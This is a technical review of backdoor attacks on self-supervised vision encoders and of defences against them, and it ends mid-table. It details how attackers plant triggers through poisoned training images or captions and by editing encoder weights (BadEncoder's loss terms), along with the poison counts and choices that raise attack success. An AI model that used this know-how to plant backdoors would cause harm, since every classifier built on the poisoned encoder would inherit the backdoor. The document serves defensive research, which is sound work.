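# Backdoors in self-supervised vision encoders and their removal by clustering and masking

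## Self-supervised encoders, backdoors and how both are measured

A self-supervised vision encoder is a neural network, trained on unlabelled images, that turns an image into a vector of numbers called its representation. Developers often build many classifiers and other systems on the same encoder. A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in the encoder. The encoder still represents ordinary images normally, but it gives an image containing a particular pattern, called the trigger, a representation that pushes the classifiers towards the attacker's chosen answer.

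Researchers first described these attacks in 2021. Two later defences try to find the attacker's images in the training data and remove them. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) introduced PatchSearch in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, and Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) introduced PoisonCAM in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*. Both methods sort the training images into clusters and then look for the small region of an image that determines its cluster.

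Backdoors are a problem because the training collections are too big to check. For the *DINOv3* family of encoders, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and automatically reduced them to 1,689 million. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* that inspecting a collection by hand would cost about as much as labelling it, which is the cost that training without labels is meant to avoid. An encoder's users are even less able to check the data. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) note in *DEFUSE* that some providers sell access to an encoder as a cloud service, so the customer sends in images and gets vectors back.

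### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning (SSL) uses a training task made from the images themselves. In most of the backdoor literature, the task is to match two views of the same image. The training program makes each view by cropping a random piece of the image, resizing it, shifting its colours and sometimes flipping it, with new random choices each time. The two views look different but show the same thing, so their representations should be close.

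He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, add a second requirement: views of different images should lie far apart. Their method, MoCo, minimises this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{a \cdot b/\tau}}{e^{a \cdot b/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a \cdot n_j/\tau}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the vectors of two views of the same image. The sum runs over the vectors *n* of *K* other images, the negatives. The constant τ, 0.07 in MoCo, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss in effect trains the encoder to pick the matching view from *K* + 1 options. More negatives give better representations, so MoCo keeps a queue of vectors from earlier batches. A second copy of the encoder computes these vectors. Its weights are a slow moving average of the first copy's, which keeps old and new vectors comparable.

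*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (BYOL; Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) drops the negatives. One network receives the first view and predicts the vector that a second network computes for the other view. The loss is 2 − 2 cos(prediction, target), which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. A network could reach zero loss without learning anything useful by giving every image the same vector, but Grill and colleagues did not see training collapse in that way. They suspect that the extra prediction layer and the slowly updated second network prevent it, but they offer no proof. After training they keep only the encoder.

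Masked autoencoders (MAE) instead learn by reconstructing missing parts of images. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut each image into square tiles and remove a random 75% of them. (Researchers call these tiles patches, the word they also use for a pasted trigger.) The encoder processes the remaining quarter, and a small second network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the missing tiles. The share removed is high because, with only a few tiles missing, the network could copy from their neighbours and learn little about objects. After training, the decoder is discarded and the encoder receives whole images.

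Current encoders combine the two ideas. DINOv3 uses an image-level matching loss and a loss for predicting the representations, rather than the pixels, of masked tiles. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) describes the same combination in DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor. Most backdoor measurements come from MoCo and BYOL, and Saha and colleagues suspect that their attack works because of the matching of views.

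### Linear probes and fine-tuning

A newly trained self-supervised encoder has no categories, so turning it into a classifier requires labelled examples. There are two usual ways to use them.

A linear probe trains a single linear layer to map the encoder's vectors to categories, while the encoder's own weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder's weights during training on labelled images. The choice can make a large difference to accuracy. With the same large MAE encoder, He and colleagues measured 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning.

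Backdoor experiments mostly use the probe, with few labels. Saha and colleagues train it on 1% or 10% of the labelled images, while Tejankar and colleagues use 1% and average their results over five runs. On the dataset both groups use, 1% is roughly 13 images per category, which is why clean accuracies in this field look low. In Saha and colleagues' tests, a clean MoCo v2 encoder reaches 49.9% with 1% of the labels and 62.2% with 10%. MAE did badly when probed with 1% of the labels, so Saha and colleagues fine-tuned it instead. Their MAE figures therefore differ from the others in both the training task and the evaluation, and they say either could explain why the attack had less effect on MAE.

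### How a backdoor gets in

The attacker picks a trigger and a target category, the class that triggered images should be assigned to. Saha and colleagues make each trigger by enlarging a random 4×4-pixel colour image to 50×50 pixels with smooth interpolation, then paste this square at a random place in the input image. It covers about 5% of a 224×224 input. According to *DeDe* (2024), a paper on detecting such attacks, the attacker aims to send triggered inputs to a chosen region of the representation space and to keep the encoder's normal function intact, because a drop in ordinary performance would reveal the attack.

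An attacker can plant a backdoor through the pretraining data. In older attacks on supervised learning, the attacker pastes the trigger on pictures of various things and labels them all as the target. SSL has no labels to falsify, so the attacker instead pastes the trigger on pictures that do show the target category, say Rottweilers, and puts them on the web for a data-collection script to find. During training, the trigger always appears with Rottweilers, so the encoder learns to represent the two alike. A classifier later built on this encoder can inherit the backdoor even if its labelled training images are clean. The attacker does not control the training and needs no knowledge of the network.

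The poison rate is the share of all pretraining images that carry the trigger. A common setting is 0.5%, or about 650 of 127,000 images. These all come from one target category of about 1,300 images, so half of that category carries the trigger. At a 1% poison rate, the whole category does. The full ImageNet has ten times as many categories, so poisoning every image in one category gives a rate of only 0.1%. This makes poison rates hard to compare across datasets.

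An attacker can also tamper with the encoder itself rather than its training data. The attacker takes or trains an encoder, changes its weights, and shares it on a public platform, as in *BadEncoder* (2021), where classifiers built on the altered encoder inherit the backdoor. This attacker controls the data, architecture and training procedure, and the victim may have no poisoned dataset to search. Saha and colleagues also mention a mixed case, in which someone trains on poisoned data and shares only the weights.

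### Counting the damage

Experiments usually use ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It has about 127,000 training images and 5,000 validation images (50 per category). Experimenters run the classifier on the validation images twice, first unaltered and then with the trigger pasted on every image. Clean accuracy is the share of images classified correctly in the first run, and patched accuracy is the share classified correctly in the second.

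A false positive is an image from another category that the classifier assigns to the target. Fifty of the 5,000 images belong to the target and cannot be false positives, which leaves 4,950. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of false positives on the patched images as a percentage of those 4,950:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{4950} \times 100$$

So 495 false positives are an ASR of 10%. Saha and colleagues report only counts, which can be divided by 49.5 to get the ASR in percent. Their average of 461 false positives for a backdoored MoCo v2 is an ASR of 9.3%.

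The clean MoCo v2 encoder in the same experiments still produced about 23 false positives on patched images, an ASR of just under 0.5%. Its accuracy fell from 49.9% to 47.0% when the trigger was present, presumably because the square hides part of the picture. Patched accuracy is therefore informative only when compared with the patched accuracy of a clean encoder.

Patched accuracy can also drop without any change in the ASR, as when the target is a Rottweiler but the trigger makes the classifier take a cat for a truck. The ASR also excludes near misses. When Saha and colleagues attacked the full ImageNet with Rottweiler as the target, many patched images were classified as other dog breeds, which the ASR doesn't count. Results also vary a good deal with the choice of target and trigger, so both groups average over the same ten pairs.

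### Clusters, precision and recall

A defender without labels can still group images by their representations, and the standard tool for this is k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm starts with *k* points as initial centres. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means is routinely used on large datasets. Siméoni and colleagues, for example, used a nested version to thin out their Instagram images.

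Tejankar and colleagues divide the ImageNet-100 training images into 1,000 clusters, averaging about 127 images each. They expect poisoned images to cluster together because a backdoored encoder gives them similar representations. The clusters also substitute for the missing category labels, so one can paste a piece of one image onto another and check whether the second image moves to a different cluster.

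Any filter that removes suspicious images can make two kinds of mistake, and two figures keep track of them. Recall is the share of the poisoned images that the filter removes. Precision is the share of the removed images that were in fact poisoned. In one of Tejankar and colleagues' experiments, with a BYOL encoder and about 650 poisoned images, PatchSearch removed 1,115 images on average. Its recall was 98.0%, so about 13 poisoned pictures stayed in. Its precision was 58.8%, so somewhere around 470 clean pictures went out with the poisoned ones. (These are averages over ten targets and do not multiply out exactly.)

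Recall and precision are each easy to raise alone. A filter that deletes the whole dataset has a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.5%, and one that deletes a single poisoned picture has perfect precision and almost no recall. Recall matters more here, because the 470 clean pictures are less than 0.4% of the training set, and Tejankar and colleagues found no significant harm from losing them. Recall may not need to be perfect, because in Saha and colleagues' tests on MoCo v2 the attack had almost no effect at a poison rate of 0.05%, or about 65 pictures.

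### Three defenders

What a defence can do depends on what the defender has in hand.

The first defender holds the training data and can train again. PatchSearch and PoisonCAM are designed for this defender, typically the organisation that makes the encoder. In Tejankar and colleagues' version, the defender trains an encoder on the suspect data, uses it to find and remove the poisoned images, and trains a second encoder on the rest. The defender does not know the trigger or the target category, and has no labels or trusted images. The drawback is the second training run. He and colleagues needed about 53 hours on eight graphics processors to train MoCo on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. DINOv3's training used 256 processors, so repeating it would require far more hardware.

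The second defender has downloaded a finished encoder and has its weights but not its pretraining data. This defender can run the encoder on any image and inspect or change its internals, but first needs to know whether it has a backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) built a test for this called DECREE, which needs no labels, no finished classifier and little or none of the pretraining data. They tried it on more than 400 backdoored encoders.

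The third defender, such as a customer of a cloud service, can only submit images and receive their vectors. This defender cannot clean the data or repair the weights and has to judge each incoming image by its vector, but can use outside resources. *DEFUSE* (Chen and colleagues) lets the defender use public image generators, other public encoders and large image collections from the internet. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder's vector with those of several trusted encoders for the same image. If they are inconsistent, the defender can reject the input or try to correct the vector before it reaches the classifier.

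## The first attacks through poisoned training images

Within a few months in 2021, three groups backdoored encoders that learn without human labels. Saha and colleagues pasted triggers on unlabelled pictures. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, pasted them on captioned pictures. *BadEncoder* changes the encoder after pretraining and leaves the pretraining data alone. Saha and colleagues claim the first backdoor attack on self-supervised learning, as does *BadEncoder*. PatchSearch and PoisonCAM are defences against the attack on unlabelled pictures.

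### One patch on half of a category

Saha and colleagues attacked six self-supervised methods on ImageNet-100: MoCo v2, BYOL, MSF, Jigsaw, RotNet and MAE. The first three match views, and MSF extends BYOL by also pulling an image towards the nearest neighbours of its second view. Jigsaw and RotNet are older and train on other tasks. Jigsaw predicts how the shuffled pieces of a picture fit together, and RotNet predicts the angle of a rotated picture.

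The experiments included ten attacks on each method, each with a different target category and a different coloured square as the trigger. Each attack poisoned 0.5% of the training images, or about 650. The linear probe used 1% of the labels, and its images were kept separate from the poisoned ones.

With the trigger on the validation images, the backdoored encoders produced on average 461 false positives for MoCo v2, 1,442 for BYOL and 830 for MSF, compared with 23, 15 and 13 for clean encoders. The backdoored figures correspond to attack success rates of 9.3%, 29.1% and 16.8%. Clean accuracy didn't fall for any of the three methods, so a user who tested only ordinary images would not have noticed the backdoor. More labelled data didn't remove it. When Saha and colleagues trained the probe on 10% of the labels, the false positives rose to 606, 1,872 and 1,491.

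The averages hide a very wide spread. These are the false positives, out of a possible 4,950, for each target with the 1% probe:

| Target category | MoCo v2 | BYOL | MSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 458 | 966 | 14 |
| Tabby cat | 1,480 | 1,869 | 35 |
| Ambulance | 103 | 916 | 2,520 |
| Pickup truck | 96 | 378 | 334 |
| Laptop | 525 | 1,823 | 1,321 |
| Goose | 352 | 2,635 | 607 |
| Pirate ship | 466 | 1,045 | 1,435 |
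| Gas mask | 235 | 3,682 | 1,309 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 243 | 289 | 624 |
| American lobster | 653 | 820 | 103 |
| Average | 461 | 1,442 | 830 |
| Average for clean encoders | 23 | 15 | 13 |

The gas mask attack sent 74% of the images to the target with BYOL and under 5% with MoCo v2. With MSF, the attack worked best when the target was the ambulance, which was one of the worst targets with MoCo v2. So how easy a category is to attack depends on the training method. Both the target and the trigger change from row to row, so it is impossible to tell from the table which matters more.

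In the Rottweiler result for MSF, the trigger greatly reduced accuracy but pushed the images to categories other than the target. Accuracy on the patched images was 38.8% with the backdoored encoder and 53.9% with the clean one, while the number of false positives was almost the same, at 14 and 15 respectively.

Saha and colleagues also varied the poison rate for MoCo v2. Doubling the rate to 1% raised the average to 1,683 false positives, an ASR of 34% and more than three and a half times as many false positives as before. Part of this increase may have occurred because, at 1%, no clean images of the target category were left to show the encoder what it looks like without the trigger. At 0.05%, the count was close to that of a clean encoder.

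The researchers also poisoned every Rottweiler image in the full ImageNet, 0.1% of the data, and trained MoCo v2 again. False positives rose from 52 to 1,013. The ASR was only about 2% because the full validation set has 50,000 images, so the attack was weaker than on ImageNet-100, even though the average there was only 461 false positives. To exploit the spillover they had seen into other dog breeds, the researchers then spread the same number of poisoned images over ten kinds of cat, adding the trigger to a tenth of each category. Five of the ten categories with the most false positives were then cats, led by the Egyptian cat with 1,538. An attacker who only needs images to be classified as some kind of cat can therefore leave most images in each category untouched.

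### Repeating the attack

Tejankar and colleagues repeated the ten attacks while developing PatchSearch and got more false positives, 703 for MoCo v2 and 2,080 for BYOL (ASRs of 14.2% and 42.0%). The check was hardly independent, since two of them had worked on the original attack and the group used the same triggers and poisoning recipe.

An outside group, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), had less success with Saha and colleagues' attack. Their paper, *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, compared six poisoning attacks under common conditions. On CIFAR10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten categories, with "truck" as the target and a 1% poison rate, Saha and colleagues' attack reached an ASR of about 13% on MoCo v2 and 39% on BYOL, where guessing gives about 10%. On ImageNet-100, it stayed near the guessing level with every training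 method they tried. Noisy Alignment, a newer attack, reached about 85% or more on the same dataset, which shows that a backdoor could be planted under their training set-up.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the older attack is sensitive to the dataset and its resolution. That alone can't explain the disagreement, since the original success was also on ImageNet-100. The spread in the table may explain some of it. The pickup truck attack on MoCo v2 had an ASR of only 1.9%, and anyone who tested that pair would have called the attack a failure. But no BYOL attack in the table had an ASR below 5.8%. The two sets of results still conflict, and the published averages are a poor guide to what a new attack of this kind would achieve.

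### Why a patch becomes part of a category

Saha and colleagues explain their attack by the trigger and the target category appearing together. Rottweilers vary in pose, lighting and background, while the coloured square looks almost the same every time. The encoder can therefore easily give two views of a poisoned picture similar vectors by detecting the square, and since only Rottweilers carry it, the encoder learns to associate it with that category. If the square later appears on a picture of a cat, the encoder responds more strongly to the square than to the cat. This explanation fits their plot of MoCo v2's representations, in which a backdoored encoder places patched images close to the target category, while a clean one scatters them among all categories.

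A rival explanation is based on random cropping. One view of a poisoned picture might contain the square while the other contains only the dog. The loss pulls the two views together, which could teach the encoder to treat the square as a dog.

To test this, Saha and colleagues trained MoCo v2 so that one view always came from the poisoned picture and the other from its clean version. If mismatched views were behind the attack, it should still have worked, but false positives fell from 461 to 52, not far above the clean encoder's 23. To check whether the encoder had had too little chance to learn what the square looks like, they also added the trigger to random pictures from all categories, another 0.5% of the data, and let it appear in both views of those. This produced 47 false positives.

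So mismatched views aren't enough to produce this attack. The test is weaker evidence for the paper's own explanation, because it also gives the encoder a reason to ignore the square. The dog is in both pictures and the square is in only one, so the easiest way to make the two vectors agree is to represent the dog and ignore the square. Mismatched views can carry a backdoor if the attacker removes the shared content that lets the encoder ignore the trigger. Dai and colleagues describe an attack called Noisy Alignment, in which the attacker puts the trigger on an unrelated picture and joins it to a picture of the target, so that one crop often contains only the trigger's side and the other only the target's.

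An experiment without a target category supports the co-occurrence explanation more directly. Saha and colleagues tested five triggers, pasting each on 5% of the training images, about 6,500 pictures from random categories. MoCo v2's accuracy on patched images averaged 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean encoder. The targeted attack had lowered accuracy by about as much (from 47.0% to 42.5%) with a tenth as many poisoned pictures. A trigger is evidently far more effective when it always appears with the same kind of object.

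The same experiment helps explain why results vary between attacks. One trigger lowered accuracy on patched images from 46.5% to 30.6%, and another had no effect. The experiment had no target, so the difference must come from the triggers themselves or from chance variation between training runs.

If view matching makes the attack possible, methods that don't match views, such as Jigsaw and RotNet, should resist it, and they did. Their backdoored encoders averaged 58 and 63 false positives, against 47 and 49 for clean ones. But these encoders are also much worse, with clean accuracies near 20%, and an encoder that barely tells categories apart may be unable to tie a trigger to one of them. With 10% of the labels, clean accuracy rose to between 35% and 41%, and the backdoored encoders still produced no more false positives than the clean ones, which is some evidence against this explanation.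 The attack did affect RotNet, though. With the trigger present, its accuracy was 34.6% for the clean encoder and 26.6% for the backdoored one, so RotNet seems to have learned something about the trigger without linking it to the target.

### Masked autoencoders

MAE doesn't pull two views together either, and Saha and colleagues' attack raised its false positives only from 13 to 82. Fine-tuning could also explain the weak result. Tejankar and colleagues also point out that the MAE encoder was a ViT-B vision transformer, while the view-matching encoders were ResNet-18s, smaller networks of an older design.

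They could separate some of these causes with MoCo-v3, a version of MoCo for vision transformers. On a ViT-B, with a linear probe and a 0.5% poison rate, MoCo-v3 produced 1,709 false positives, so the transformer offers no protection. Fine-tuning reduced the number to 686, which is still seven times the 98 that Tejankar and colleagues measured for fine-tuned MAE. The MAE figure covers only four of the ten targets, but a gap that large suggests that MAE's training task provides some of the resistance.

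Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, removed the fine-tuning and used a linear probe throughout. They trained MAE on 20 ImageNet categories, poisoned 4.5% of the images (about 90% of the target category), and tested classifiers on three datasets. They counted an attack as successful whenever the classifier assigned a patched image to the target category, even if the image belonged there, so a perfect classifier for ten categories would score 10%.

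A single trigger again had little effect. On STL10, a dataset with ten categories, the attack success rate was 28.9% for the backdoored encoder and 15.1% for the clean one. Shen and colleagues suspected that masking was the reason, since MAE hides 75% of each picture in training and the encoder often doesn't see the trigger. When they pasted nine copies of the trigger on each poisoned picture, the success rate rose from 28.9% to 97.7% on STL10 and from 21.4% to 61.0% on the 20 ImageNet categories. They also report 98.9% on CIFAR10, but this overstates the poisoning's effect because the clean encoder already assigned 57% of the patched CIFAR10 images to the target.

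MAE is therefore not immune, but this attack is much easier to notice because nine 50×50 squares cover up to 45% of a 224×224 picture. Against view-matching encoders, the attack works without repeating the trigger. When Tejankar and colleagues pasted five triggers on each poisoned picture instead of one, false positives for MoCo-v3 rose only from 1,709 to 1,997.

Masking can't be the whole explanation either. Shen and colleagues ran the same attacks on CAE, a related method that hides only 50% of each picture, so a trigger should survive more often. Yet CAE was harder to attack. With nine triggers it scored 15.7% on STL10, against 12.5% for a clean encoder. The choice of trigger also made a large difference for MAE. Nine plain white squares scored 7.2% on STL10, while one of the coloured squares scored 62.7% on STL10 but 0% on both CIFAR10 and the ImageNet categories. Shen and colleagues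 guess at the pattern's role but leave the question to later work.

### Newer view-matching encoders

The attack also works on encoders newer than those of 2021. Besides the MoCo-v3 result at a poison rate of 0.5%, Tejankar and colleagues measured an ASR of 51.2% at 1%. The MoCo-v3 encoder was larger and more accurate than the original MoCo v2, and it was easier to backdoor.

*How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) also removes Saha and colleagues' requirement that the attacker know which pictures show the target category. Its attacks need no category labels and come in a clustering variant and a contrastive variant. On ImageNet-100, the clustering variant reached ASRs of 37% against MoCo-v3 and 21% against DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2 and DINOv3. The contrastive variant reached 70% and 55%, respectively. DINO's successors add masked-tile prediction and train on vastly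 more images, and either change could affect how vulnerable they are to poisoned data.

### Poisoned pictures with captions

Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. CLIP's loss has the same form as MoCo's, but the matching pair is a picture and its caption. CLIP can classify pictures without labelled examples (zero-shot classification). The user writes a short description of each category, and CLIP picks the category whose description has the vector closest to the picture's.

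To plant a backdoor for "basketball", for example, the attacker searches the dataset for captions containing the word and attaches them to unrelated pictures, each with a checkerboard pasted on it. The checkerboard is 16×16 pixels, less than 1% of the picture. Training can reduce the loss on such a pair by moving the picture's vector towards the caption's or vice versa, but only the first puts the backdoor in the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis therefore use many different captions, so that changing the checkerboard's representation is easier than changing those of all the captions.

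They trained CLIP 32 times for each setting on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned pictures from the web. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. The poisoned models weren't significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures.

This is a higher success rate than Saha and colleagues got from most of their attacks, at a fiftieth of the poison rate. But the attacker has a big advantage, because a false caption works much like a false label. Dai and colleagues consider the attack easier than poisoning images alone and leave it out of their comparison for that reason. The success rates also aren't quite comparable. Carlini and Terzis found that a linear probe on the same image encoder could be unaffected by the backdoor even when the zero-shot classifier was affected, and they had no explanation.

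Larger encoders were easier to attack. In Carlini and Terzis' tests, the backdoor attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked on one with 5 million, and always worked on one with 30 million.

### Share or number

The poison rate in the CLIP attack was fifty times lower than in Saha and colleagues' main experiment, but the number of poisoned pictures was only about half as large, 300 against 650. This raises the question of whether an attacker needs a certain share of the training data or just a certain number of pictures. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker would need more than 8 million pictures to poison DINOv3's 1,689 million images, but a few hundred or a few thousand might be enough if only the number matters.

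Carlini and Terzis tested this by varying the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed. They measured how similar the encoder's outputs were for two unrelated pictures carrying the trigger, compared with two ordinary pictures, because this took less computing time than measuring the success rate. In the 3-million-pair experiment with 0.01% poison, two triggered pictures had an average similarity of 0.78, about five standard deviations above the usual 0.1.

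With 300 poisoned pairs, this measure hardly changed as the dataset grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With only 75 poisoned pairs, it held steady up to a million pairs and declined at two and three million. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the number of poisoned pairs rather than the poison rate, unless that number is too small. How many pairs are enough depends on the trigger. In a separate test, 75 pairs had a clear effect when the checkerboard was always in the same corner and almost none when its position varied. Above about 300 pairs, varying the position gave the stronger attack.

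Their other attack, which makes CLIP misclassify one particular picture, fits this pattern less well. It succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs among 3 million, but 20% of the time with fifteen among the 15 million pairs of another collection, YFCC. If only the number of poisoned pairs mattered, fifteen should have done better than three. However, the two collections differ in more than size. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the somewhat weaker results of its own attacks on YFCC to that collection's noisier data.

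Yao and colleagues put the trigger in the text, so that a caption containing it retrieves pictures of boats. They trained CLIP on a million image-caption pairs from each collection. On Conceptual Captions, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs among the million were enough to bring more than 80% of the target pictures into the top five results. In their single-picture attack, adding poisoned pairs helped up to 35 per picture and made little difference beyond that. Every test used a million pairs in total, so the results don't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or on their share of the dataset.

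*SilentCall* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters, though it studied language models. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

For encoders trained on images alone, the closest thing to a test of whether the share of poisoned pictures matters is a comparison of Saha and colleagues' two Rottweiler attacks on MoCo v2, which used the same trigger. On ImageNet-100 they poisoned about 650 pictures, 0.5% of the data, and got an ASR of 9.3%. On the full ImageNet they poisoned about 1,300, or 0.1%, and got 2%. Twice as many pictures had much less effect, which suggests that the share does matter. But the full ImageNet has many more dog breeds that a patched picture can be mistaken for, and the ASR doesn't count those mistakes, whereas accuracy does. On ImageNet-100, patched accuracy was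 46.4% with the clean encoder and 35.1% with the backdoored one, a relative loss of about 24%. On the full ImageNet it was 25.1% and 19.5%, a relative loss of about 22%. By that measure the trigger did nearly the same harm at a fifth of the poison rate, though with twice as many poisoned pictures. The question is still open for these encoders, since this is a single pair of target and trigger and results vary widely between pairs.

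## How a backdoor passes from the encoder to the classifiers built on it

An encoder only turns images into vectors, so a backdoor in it has no visible effect until someone trains a classifier on those vectors. That classifier can inherit the backdoor even when its labelled training images are clean, because of where the encoder places triggered images in the vector space.

### Inside the target's region

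A linear probe has a vector of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, for each category *c*. Given an image's vector *v*, it computes one score per category and picks the category with the highest score:

$$\text{prediction} = \arg\max_c \,(w_c \cdot v + b_c)$$

A category's region of the representation space is the set of vectors that the probe assigns to that category. Training shifts these regions until, for example, the Rottweiler region contains the vectors of most of the labelled Rottweiler images. A clean encoder gives a cat image with the trigger much the same vector as any other cat image. A backdoored encoder moves that vector towards those of Rottweilers, and if it lands inside the Rottweiler region, the probe classifies the image as a Rottweiler.

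Training the probe doesn't correct this, because none of the labelled images contains the trigger, so training doesn't penalise the probe for classifying triggered pictures as Rottweilers. Consistent with this, Saha and colleagues found that a probe trained with ten times as many labels produced more false positives.

The attack works only if the classifier has a category, either the target or something similar, where the encoder places the triggered images. When Saha and colleagues poisoned the Rottweilers in the full ImageNet, the five categories with the most false positives were Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler. They probably listed these in descending order, in which case each of the other four breeds received more than the 1,013 pictures that went to the target. A classifier with a single category for dogs would presumably label all of these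 pictures as dogs, and the attack would look far more successful than its ASR of 2% suggests.

A classifier for traffic signs has no category for dogs or anything like them. The encoder might still place the triggered pictures close together, so the classifier could give many of them the same wrong answer, but the attacker would not control which one.

### A target from outside the pretraining categories

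In the ImageNet experiments, the classifier's categories matched those in the pretraining data. Encoders are more often used for other tasks, and Tejankar and colleagues tested such a case with Food101, a set of photos of 101 dishes. They pasted the trigger on 700 photos of one dish and added them to the ImageNet-100 pretraining images, for a poison rate of about 0.55%. They then trained a BYOL encoder on the mixture and a linear classifier on Food101's training images.

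With a clean encoder, the trigger produced 28 false positives on average, out of a possible 5,000. With the backdoored encoders it produced 3,127, an ASR of 62.5%. Accuracy on ordinary food pictures stayed at about 48%, while accuracy on patched ones was 12.4%, compared with 39.4% for the clean encoder. The average covers four attacks, which again varied widely:

| Target dish | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, backdoored encoder |
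|---|---|---|
| Chicken curry | 24 | 3,438 |
| Steak | 24 | 2,596 |
| Panna cotta | 23 | 2,158 |
| Deviled eggs | 41 | 4,317 |

The attack was stronger here than in the same group's BYOL experiments on ImageNet-100 categories, where the ASR averaged 42.0%. This may be because all of the target category's pretraining images carried the trigger, rather than half of them, and the classifier was trained on the whole labelled training set, rather than 1% of it. In Saha and colleagues' tests on MoCo v2, poisoning the whole category and adding labels had each increased the false positives.

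The attacker can therefore choose a target that wasn't already in the pretraining data by guessing what someone will later want to classify and getting triggered pictures of it into that data.

### Fine-tuning weakens the link

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's vectors, so it could separate images patched with the trigger from those of the target class. In Tejankar and colleagues' MoCo-v3 experiment with 1% of the labels, fine-tuning cut false positives from 1,709 to 686 and the attack success rate from 34.5% to 13.9%. Accuracy on patched images rose from 46.9% to 63.3%.

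Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The fine-tuned classifiers produced only 18 false positives on the same images without the trigger, and adding the trigger multiplied that number by almost forty. This is probably because fine-tuning starts from the backdoored weights and uses images without the trigger. It can disturb the encoder's response to the trigger, but nothing in the training specifically corrects it.

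Fine-tuning with more labels may remove more of the backdoor. Across four MAE encoders, the average number of false positives fell from 98 with 1% of the labels to 40 with 10%. Linear probes showed the opposite trend, although the backdoor in MAE was weak to begin with. Tejankar and colleagues expect a very high learning rate to erase the backdoor along with useful knowledge from pretraining. Fine-tuning also requires the user to store a separate copy of the network for every task.

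### Changing a finished encoder

An attacker who poisons the training data relies on training to place the triggered images near the target. The attack in *BadEncoder*, by Jinyuan Jia, Yupei Liu and Neil Zhenqiang Gong, places them there directly by changing the weights of an already trained encoder.

The attacker could be the organisation that made the encoder, or an outsider who downloads a clean one, alters it and publishes the result. The attacker needs the clean encoder, a set of unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target category, called the reference image, which can come from the web. The attacker doesn't need the victim's labelled images and can't interfere with the training of the classifier.

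The attack has two goals. Triggered images should get the same answer as the reference image, and everything else should work as before. Jia and colleagues write these goals as three loss terms. Let *f* be the clean encoder and *f′* the altered one, *r* the reference image, *x* one of *N* unlabelled images, and *x* ⊕ *e* the same image with the trigger. For a single target and a single reference image, the terms are:

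$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \cos\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\cos\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \cos\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

The attacker starts from the clean encoder's weights and minimises a weighted sum of three terms. The first term is lowest when every triggered image has the same direction in representation space as the reference image. The second keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it. Without this term, the altered encoder could place the triggered images and the reference image together, but far from the target category. The third keeps ordinary images in place, so that classifiers remain accurate.

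Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn to see whether the attack needed all of them. With all three, the ASR was 99.7%. It fell to 59.2% without the second term and to about 9% without the first or third. Removing the third term also reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images from about 76% to 50%. The ASR fell in that case because the less accurate classifier no longer assigned the reference image to the target class.

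The attack's success can depend heavily on the reference image. In a test with three pictures of trucks, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.7% with the first picture, 11.6% with the second and 0.2% with the third. The classifier had misclassified the second and third pictures, and evidently put the triggered images in the same wrong categories. An attacker who can't see the classifier can't be sure which picture will work, but can use several at once. With all three trucks as reference images, the ASR was 99.2%.

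### Results on four encoders

Jia and colleagues trained two encoders themselves, one on CIFAR10 and the other on STL10, using SimCLR, a view-matching method that uses negatives, as MoCo does. They also altered copies of two published encoders, one that Google trained on ImageNet and the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP. The classifiers sorted traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset), digits from house numbers (SVHN) or everyday objects (STL10, or CIFAR10 for the encoder trained on STL10). In most tests the classifier was a small network with two hidden layers. For CLIP they also tried zero-shot classification.

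The table gives the share of triggered images that the classifier assigned to the target, in percent, first with the clean encoder and then with the backdoored one:

| Encoder | Traffic signs | Digits | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on CIFAR10 | 2.8 → 98.6 | 37.5 → 99.1 | 10.4 → 99.7 |
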